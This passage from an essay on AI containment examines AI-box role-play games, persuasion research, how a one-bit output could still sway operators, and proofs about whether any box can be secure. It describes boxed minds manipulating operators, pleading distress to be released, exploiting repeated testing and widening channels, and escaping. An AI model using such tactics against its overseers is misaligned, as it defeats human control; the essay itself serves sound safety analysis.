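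Tuxedage then lost two games played for more money. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage had estimated his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers had estimated them at 2% and below 1%. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had nearly given in, although one had negotiated the right to decide the facts of the imaginary world. In 2024, a player called datawitch, who had thought it impossible to lose, released the AI played by a housemate called Ra, and described the game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

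| AI player | What the gatekeeper gained or saved by holding out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Thousands of dollars | Released once, kept in twice |
| Tuxedage against SoundLogic, 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage, two later games in 2013 | $750 each | Kept in both times |
| Ra, 2024 | Nothing | Released |

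A single honest release refutes the claim that nobody could be talked into letting the AI out, and Yudkowsky said this was the point of the games. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen. Tuxedage had also lost an earlier game as the AI, so Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won four games out of nine. Even if those nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

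The publicly reported games were not a random sample. A commenter on datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper and never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Suppose that gatekeepers win 95 games out of 100, but only a tenth of those wins become public, while every game the AI wins does. The AI would then win about a third of the public games. Because the logs are secret, a gatekeeper might also pretend to have lost in order to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Another commenter suggested that a trusted third party read the logs and publish only a few bits, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe.

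The stakes may matter too. The AI won only one of the five games in which releasing it cost the gatekeeper hundreds of dollars or more. The gatekeeper in that game later said the money hadn't mattered to him, and he remained in favour of boxing. Two of datawitch's readers offered $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get past them. Real operators would have much more than $10,000 to lose, but also more to gain, because a real AI might have a cure for cancer. They would also have to hold out for years.

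### How persuasive current models are

Researchers now have better measurements of how well AIs persuade people, though not of whether AIs can persuade a gatekeeper. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people chatted with one of four models, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched either a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing for the same position or an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5. In a typical chat, the person typed 68 words and the model wrote 614.

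Chen and colleagues measured opinions straight after the chat, so some of the effect may have faded by the next day. The chats probably also held people's attention longer than the video did. And a gatekeeper has a reason to resist, unlike most people answering a survey.

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, Clark (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to the gatekeeper's position. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, so being misled might cost them money. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. According to Clark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether arguing for true or false answers.

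That model is now more than two years old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models are generally more persuasive, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people in which training and prompting affected persuasiveness far more than model size did. A mind far cleverer than its operators would probably be at least as persuasive as a chatbot from 2024.

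### What a bit can do to its readers

All this persuasion was done in words, and the two games that Tuxedage lost for $750 ran to about 13,000 and 17,000 of them. A single 0 or 1 can't convey an argument, a plea or a threat, so a mind in a one-bit box can't persuade its reader to let it out.

A single bit can influence its readers by prompting them to make arguments they already have. Suppose half the staff believe the mind is safe and the other half believe it is dangerous. After a 0, the first group will speak up at the next meeting, and after a 1, the second group will. The mind may therefore determine which group wins without writing either group's argument. If it can predict the staff well enough, it can send whichever bit leads them towards the decision it prefers.

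The bit is most dangerous when the people who read it are hoping for a particular answer. Developers who have spent years on a design want to hear that it is safe. Their response plan may say that a 0 leads only to a second test, but after a 0 they may feel entitled to skip that test and release the mind. The 2ⁿ bound gives no protection if a 0 leads to release. One of datawitch's readers argued that laboratories already rely on something similar, because their staff read a model's output before approving it for wider use, and that the staff are probably too confident that they can't be misled.

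Developers who hope for a clean reading can also corrupt the evidence before anyone acts on it. Suppose they use the instrument that catches 95% of hostile minds, blame every alarm on a fault, and keep testing under new conditions until they get a clean reading, up to ten tests in all. If the errors are independent, a hostile mind has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of passing at least once. Nearly every benign mind will pass as well. If the operators started with a 10% suspicion, a pass would reduce it only to 4.3%, whereas a pass on a single test would have reduced it to 0.6%. The developers would probably trust the repeated tests more because they seem more thorough.

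An alarming or exciting bit creates a different temptation, to ask the mind for more. If a 1 means that the mind has found a flaw in a reactor, the operators will badly want to know what the flaw is. If it means that the mind has a cure for a disease, patients will want the cure. A single bit can make people want a longer message, which could contain everything that one bit can't. A mind that wants a conversation will send whichever bit is more likely to start one, whether or not that bit is true.

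### How the channel widens

Operators may also widen the channel gradually. If they ask one yes-or-no question a week, then after a year the mind has chosen among 2⁵² possible series of answers, or about 4.5 thousand trillion. If the answers seem useful, the operators may also allow "undetermined", which brings each answer to 1.6 bits. Then they may ask for a probability, at about ten bits, and later for a sentence of explanation, at a few hundred. They can defend each step by citing the good record so far. But a hostile mind that wanted a wider channel would have produced the same record, so it is poor evidence that the next step is safe.

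The role-plays contain a small example of this. Under the rules, the gatekeeper wins by reaching the end of the two hours, but the game may continue if the AI can keep the gatekeeper talking. Datawitch could have won by leaving on time, but played against Ra for about four hours and typed the release well after the limit. In one game that Tuxedage lost as the AI, the gatekeeper had to leave as soon as the time was up. Tuxedage thought this had probably prevented a victory, and resolved to play only against people with at least four hours free.

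Owners also face financial pressure to read more than one bit. If a sealed probe costs $10 million to run, its owners spend that much on one bit and then burn records that might be worth far more to their engineers. A rival that reads everything its AI writes may learn faster. Another of datawitch's readers thought it silly, in retrospect, that the game assumed people would hesitate to release a dangerous AI. The reader wrote that companies connect their AIs to the internet almost at once because they have to pay for the research somehow. Datawitch agreed that nobody uses AI boxes in real life.

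This is a strong objection to running an AI for profit in a box. It is weaker against a probe that a company uses once to test a design it hopes to sell, because the company can still earn money from the design if it passes. But the test delays the sale, and a company racing its competitors may skip it.

### Whether it is wrong to destroy the mind

Compassion might also lead operators to open the box. In 2015, the players of one AI-box game published their conversation. The gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0%, but released an AI whose main plea was that it felt cramped and frustrated in confinement. A mind limited to one bit of output can't plead like this, but operators may sympathise with it anyway.

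A reader who raised a moral objection in a 2010 LessWrong thread could understand keeping the power to destroy an AI as a defence in case it proved hostile. But the reader said that from the point of view of an AI made to be destroyed, its creator is hostile.

The proposal's author appealed to the future benefits and also replied that a short life, especially an enjoyable one, seemed better than never existing. The author preferred that the AI enjoy its life, or at least feel no pain, and saw no reason to expect that humans are a simulated AI's model of its creators, which would require three levels of simulation.

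The appeal to a short life answers only part of the objection. A short life may be better than none, but that doesn't make it harmless to end one. We wouldn't accept this defence from parents who had a child for an experiment and killed it afterwards. The appeal to future benefits has to be weighed against the number of minds destroyed. If operators test 1,000 minds in sealed probes and a tenth of them are hostile, they destroy 900 benign minds along with 100 hostile ones, which may also be able to suffer.

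How much this matters depends on whether such a mind has experiences, or interests that death would frustrate. Nobody has a test that settles this, and a one-bit box makes it harder to find out. The box blocks honest complaints along with manipulation, so a mind in distress has no way to tell anyone.

The operators can reduce the wrong they may be doing to the mind. They could make the simulated world pleasant, run fewer and shorter tests, or use an instrument to check for signs of distress. They could also encrypt and store the mind instead of destroying it, in case people one day know how to revive it safely, but an accomplice could steal the stored copy. Mercy may also have a practical benefit. Negozio (2025) argues in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* that boxed AIs that expect termination might as well risk everything on cheating or escaping.

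If the test is needed to prevent a catastrophe, that may justify destroying a mind that can suffer. A company that only wants to launch a product sooner has a much weaker case. The operators should decide whether destroying the mind is justified before they switch it on, because afterwards they can't be sure it isn't influencing their decision.

### Binding the readers

The obvious remedy is to fix the response plan in advance, but a promise to follow it may not be enough. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers to commit beforehand to keeping the AI in, whatever happened. Datawitch was certain beforehand of doing so and still let the AI out. The gatekeepers had only their resolve to rely on, because the rules let them release the AI at any moment.

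Operators can give up the power to release the mind. If the device destroys the mind before displaying the bit, they can't later release that mind out of hope or pity. They can also schedule a single test, so that nobody can repeat it until it passes, and make the device unable to print more than one bit. But they could still build another box and run the same program the next day with a wider channel. A rule that any change to the plan must wait three months would give them time to calm down, though it might also stop them from reacting to an emergency they hadn't foreseen.

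Another remedy is to separate the people who ask from the people who decide. The researchers could write the question and put instructions in two sealed envelopes, marked 0 and 1. A clerk who doesn't know the question would then read the bit, open the matching envelope and do what it says. The clerk has no hopes about the answer, and the researchers can't reinterpret it before someone acts on it. The researchers will still learn the answer soon, when their project goes ahead or closes. And a clerk who doesn't understand the experiment may not notice that something has gone wrong.

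A committee could do the clerk's job with more understanding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reassuring bit will lead each of its five members to vote to ignore the plan. If they judged independently, a majority would vote that way less than 1% of the time. But they all see the same bit, and they may work for the same company and want the same bonus, so the real figure could be close to 10%. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to, and left them for other people to run. We would learn more about real operators from such games than from the ones in the table.

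The most drastic remedy is to take people out of the exchange. In Negozio's proposal, several very different superintelligences in separate boxes check one another's proofs that they share human values, and one is released once enough reliable superintelligences have approved its proof. Negozio argues that minds which can't communicate will agree consistently only on the truth, but they might independently work out the same convenient lie. The proposal also assumes that the boxes are secure. People would still have to decide beforehand to let this process release a superintelligence based on a proof that none of them had checked.

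## Arguments that no box can be made secure

The weaknesses described so far belong to particular boxes or operators, and better engineering or stricter rules might remove them. Some writers argue that no improvement could be enough. They appeal to the theory of computation, the way small risks add up, the limits of weaker minds, and the fact that a useful box has to let something out.

### A test for every harmful program

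Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a second program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts. If Halt predicts that the second program will finish, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

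Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harmful programs:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always report correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, runs a procedure that harms people.
3. T harms nobody by itself, because it is an isolated calculation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
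4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example with no prankster. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program on every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut, but this doesn't rule out a later number opening it.

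Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and that its input includes the state of the world. Other writers reach similar conclusions from Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends the halting result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs share or all lack. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should build both alignment and a guarantee of halting into an AI's architecture, instead of trying to add alignment afterwards.

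### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that a mind can get out of a box. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A box that never lets the mind act fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. Step 3 even assumes a perfect box, since it relies on an isolated calculation harming nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the theorem by imagining that experts have already contained an AI perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out, and the theorem sets a limit on what such tests can establish.

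Operators don't need a perfect filter to run a one-bit box, because the box confines harmful and harmless minds alike. But the theorem limits what they can learn from the bit. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone who watches long enough will catch a program that breaks a rule, but that no method of checking evidence can identify every program that never breaks it. In the factory example, a 1 proves that the AI took more than half of the resources during the run, while a 0 shows only that it didn't do so in the steps that the simulation ran.

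For a run of fixed length, the question can always be answered. To find out whether the AI passes 5,000 units within a billion steps, the operators can run it for a billion steps, as a sealed probe does. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof again uses the prankster, whose program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts before the time runs out. A sealed probe is therefore close to the best possible general test of what a program does in a given number of steps.

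Real computers also have finite memory, which makes it possible in theory, but rarely in practice, to determine whether a program will ever misbehave. A machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If it hasn't misbehaved after 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same steps forever and never misbehave. But with just 300 bits, 2^m far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

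A checker can avoid dangerous mistakes by refusing any program it isn't sure about. Some operating systems, for example, admit eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the kernel, only if they can prove them safe. This means rejecting some harmless programs. For any reliable set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rules, that they can't certify. The program searches for its own safety certificate and does something unsafe only if it finds one. Reliable rules never issue that certificate, so the program is harmless. Operators who fear hostile minds can accept rejecting a few harmless designs, but they can't safely rely on a quick test that usually works. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. But seven quick checkers were wrong every time about programs written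 to defeat them, and a hostile mind is much more like those programs than like a random one.

The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving things about a particular program. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply, and they think that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change will be too general for such methods. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, although its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice. Nobody has built a leading AI in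 this way, so CSER's reply is more convincing about boxes, which engineers write line by line, than about the AIs inside them.

Moon and Varshney (2026) give a proof of this kind about a container in *Containment Verification*. They study PocketFlow, a small piece of software that carries out an AI's requests, and assume those requests could be anything. A proof checker confirmed that PocketFlow follows its safety policy whatever the AI requests. The proof doesn't require solving the halting problem, because it doesn't involve analyzing the AI. For a one-bit box, the only possible requests would be "0" and "1".

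The guarantee covers only effects that pass through this interface. Moon and Varshney exclude operating system and hardware bugs, and mention a flaw that went undiscovered in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade. They also exclude truthfulness, so even a perfect proof about the container would not make the bit more likely to be true.

### Small risks that add up

Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that even a very reliable box may fail if people run it for long enough. They imagine a radio message from another civilisation that offers friendship and a "galactic library", in the form of an AI that will learn our language and answer questions. A cautious government runs the AI on a computer in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it at any moment.

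Hippke and Learned expect people to open the box. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer might agree to much more. Whistle-blowers might tell the public about the AI, and a cult might form around its promises. If most voters then wanted to release it, a democratic government might have to agree, and a dictatorship could refuse only until somebody overthrew it. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has any chance of escaping in any given period, it will eventually escape.

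They give no figures, but if the chance of escape were, for example, 1% a month, the AI would have about a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of staying in for ten years, and so about a 70% chance of getting out by then.

| Chance of escape each month | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

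In every row the chance eventually approaches 100%, but in the last row it takes about 58,000 years to reach 50%. People might reasonably treat such a box as secure.

Escape isn't certain if the risk shrinks fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first month and halves every month after that. The monthly risks add up to 2%, and the total chance of escape can't exceed their sum, even if the box runs forever. If the risk instead falls more slowly, to 1/2 of 1% in the second month, 1/3 of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the AI will escape eventually, though its chance of escaping within ten years is only about 5%.

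Operators would struggle to make a box that much safer every month, especially while the mind inside was learning about the box. It is easier to stop running the mind. A sealed probe runs once, perhaps for an hour, and then destroys the mind. If the risk in that hour is one in a million, so is the total risk from that probe.

A figure such as 1% a month may also be misleading if it reflects ignorance about the box. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the box has a flaw the mind would find in the first month, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw. The chance of escape is then 1% after a month and still 1% after a century.

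The argument becomes stronger again when many people use boxes. If laboratories around the world ran 1,000 sealed probes, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. Destroying each mind after its run does not reduce the risk from the next one. Hippke and Learned also point out that if the aliens keep repeating their message, amateurs may receive it too, and then nobody can contain it. Similarly, testing an AI carefully in a sealed probe offers little protection if anyone can download the AI and run it without a box.

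Most of the escapes Hippke and Learned describe begin with a conversation. They consider conversation necessary because the experiment would have no benefit without it. A one-bit box has some benefit without conversation, so it avoids the bribes and pleas, but it would still face political pressure to replace it with a wider channel.

Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read such a message, because they believe that the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. In their view, only people who refuse to take any risk should destroy it.

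### Options that a weaker mind can't list

Designers usually secure a box by thinking of ways out and blocking them, so a mind that can think of more ways out than they can has an advantage. Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. His *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the website Arbital, compares a novice with a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock the board over.

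The classic reason for such unpredictability is that the agent is cleverer than we are. The Arbital page explains that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it does by making the predicted moves. Yampolskiy (2019) similarly claims in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its goals.

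People might not recognise a solution when they saw it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone from the 11th century who couldn't tell from the plans for a modern air conditioner that it would cool a room, because they wouldn't know the physical laws it relies on. The page says such surprises are most likely in rich domains, such as human psychology, where we don't know all the rules.

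This is a strong argument against trusting a list of blocked exits, but people can sometimes limit an agent without listing its strategies. We can't predict which move Deep Blue will make, but we know it will be legal. The 2ⁿ bound works the same way, because its proof covers every strategy without describing any of them. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow and the guarantee from homomorphic encryption also cover strategies that nobody has thought of.

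Even the strongest version of the claim makes an exception for simple enough domains. According to the page *strong uncontainability*, every agent is containable at noughts and crosses, as far as we can imagine, provided there is no real opponent to manipulate. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, whereas a one-bit channel has only two possible outputs. Real people receive that output, but the mind has only a 0 or a 1 with which to manipulate them.

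The mind also runs on a physical machine, where the rules are much harder to list, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the claim that engineers have found every covert channel.

### Löb's theorem and the stronger program

Hein and Baxter (2018) try to prove that a weaker mind can't prove that a stronger one is safe. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, they imagine a space probe whose onboard AI meets a more advanced alien AI. They argue that even with the alien AI's complete code, the probe's AI couldn't prove that the alien AI is safe, because a checker must be at least as powerful as the program it checks.

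They rely on Löb's theorem, which concerns any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let X be a statement, and let ProofSeeker be a program that searches through all possible proofs and stops only if it finds a valid proof of X. The theorem is that if the system can prove "if ProofSeeker stops, then X is true", it can already prove X.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X" only if it can prove X. Suppose X is "0 = 1". A consistent system can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" either. It therefore can't prove that it will never prove a falsehood, even though we would expect a good system to be able to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

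Hein and Baxter let X be "the alien program is safe" and treat the AI on the probe as ProofSeeker. They argue that ProofSeeker can't prove the alien program safe, because proving the required statement would contradict its inferior powers of deduction.

That doesn't follow from Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own proofs and doesn't compare weaker programs with stronger ones. Hein and Baxter add the claim about inferior deduction themselves, and it already contains most of their conclusion. It is also false as a general rule. A program could spend a year finding proofs that a very simple checker could not find, then erase them all and print a 0. If only the program's last line can print anything, the checker can still prove that it never prints a 1.

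Pérez-Acle's results support a more limited version of the claim. A checker that is always right about every program using up to *m* bits of memory must itself use roughly *m* bits or more. It can be much smaller if it needs to be right about only one program, or if it is allowed to give no answer.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle when one system has to trust another's reasoning in general. Hein and Baxter took the idea from research on how an AI could trust an improved version of itself, which has produced several proposed ways around the obstacle. Operators would face a similar problem if they accepted a mind's unchecked claim that it had found a proof. But the verifier in a provability oracle checks each step of each proof, so it requires no assumptions about the mind's reasoning.

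### Leakproof boxes and useful ones

Chalmers's dilemma, that a virtual world is either pointless or not leakproof, applies to any box that people want to learn from. He also argues that a small leak can lead to a complete escape. A mind far beyond ours could work out human psychology and what to tell us to be let out. If it knew enough about people, it might not even need to talk to us, because it could persuade anyone watching by how it acted. Operators would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well. But people design the virtual world, so it may contain clues about them, and even without them the AI might try to win over possible designers. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will. He has hopes for boxes only with earlier, weaker AIs, which he thinks are almost certainly safer in a virtual world than in physical bodies.

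Yampolskiy meant his protocol only to gain time, and thought it unlikely that anyone could confine an AI securely for long. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his rule that operators should never let an AI out of the box, whatever the circumstances.

His later work is more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

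A one-bit box isn't leakproof either, but one bit can't carry the arguments Chalmers has in mind, or behaviour designed to win over an audience. The 2ⁿ bound holds however well the mind understands people, so the operators don't have to keep it ignorant of human psychology.

This answer works only if the operators observe nothing else. Chalmers's virtual world is interesting because researchers can watch what happens in it, which they can't do with a sealed probe. Whether one bit is useful enough to justify that loss is the same dispute that arose over proof checkers.

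Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety is harder to meet, because even the best one-bit box has some risk. But operators have to compare that risk with those of running the mind without a box, which is more dangerous, or leaving it switched off, which is safer only if nobody else runs it. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this relaxed attitude would be justified with a superintelligence. That is a good reason to demand a far lower risk from a box than from a phone, but it doesn't show that engineers can't build a box that safe.

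Chalmers's dilemma arises again when the operators want more from the mind than a test result. He suggests that if early AIs prove helpful, people might gradually remove the barriers, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs bodies and access to their own code. Many of the benefits he expects from advanced AI depend on such access. Once the mind was out, the operators would rely on what they had learned about it while it was boxed.
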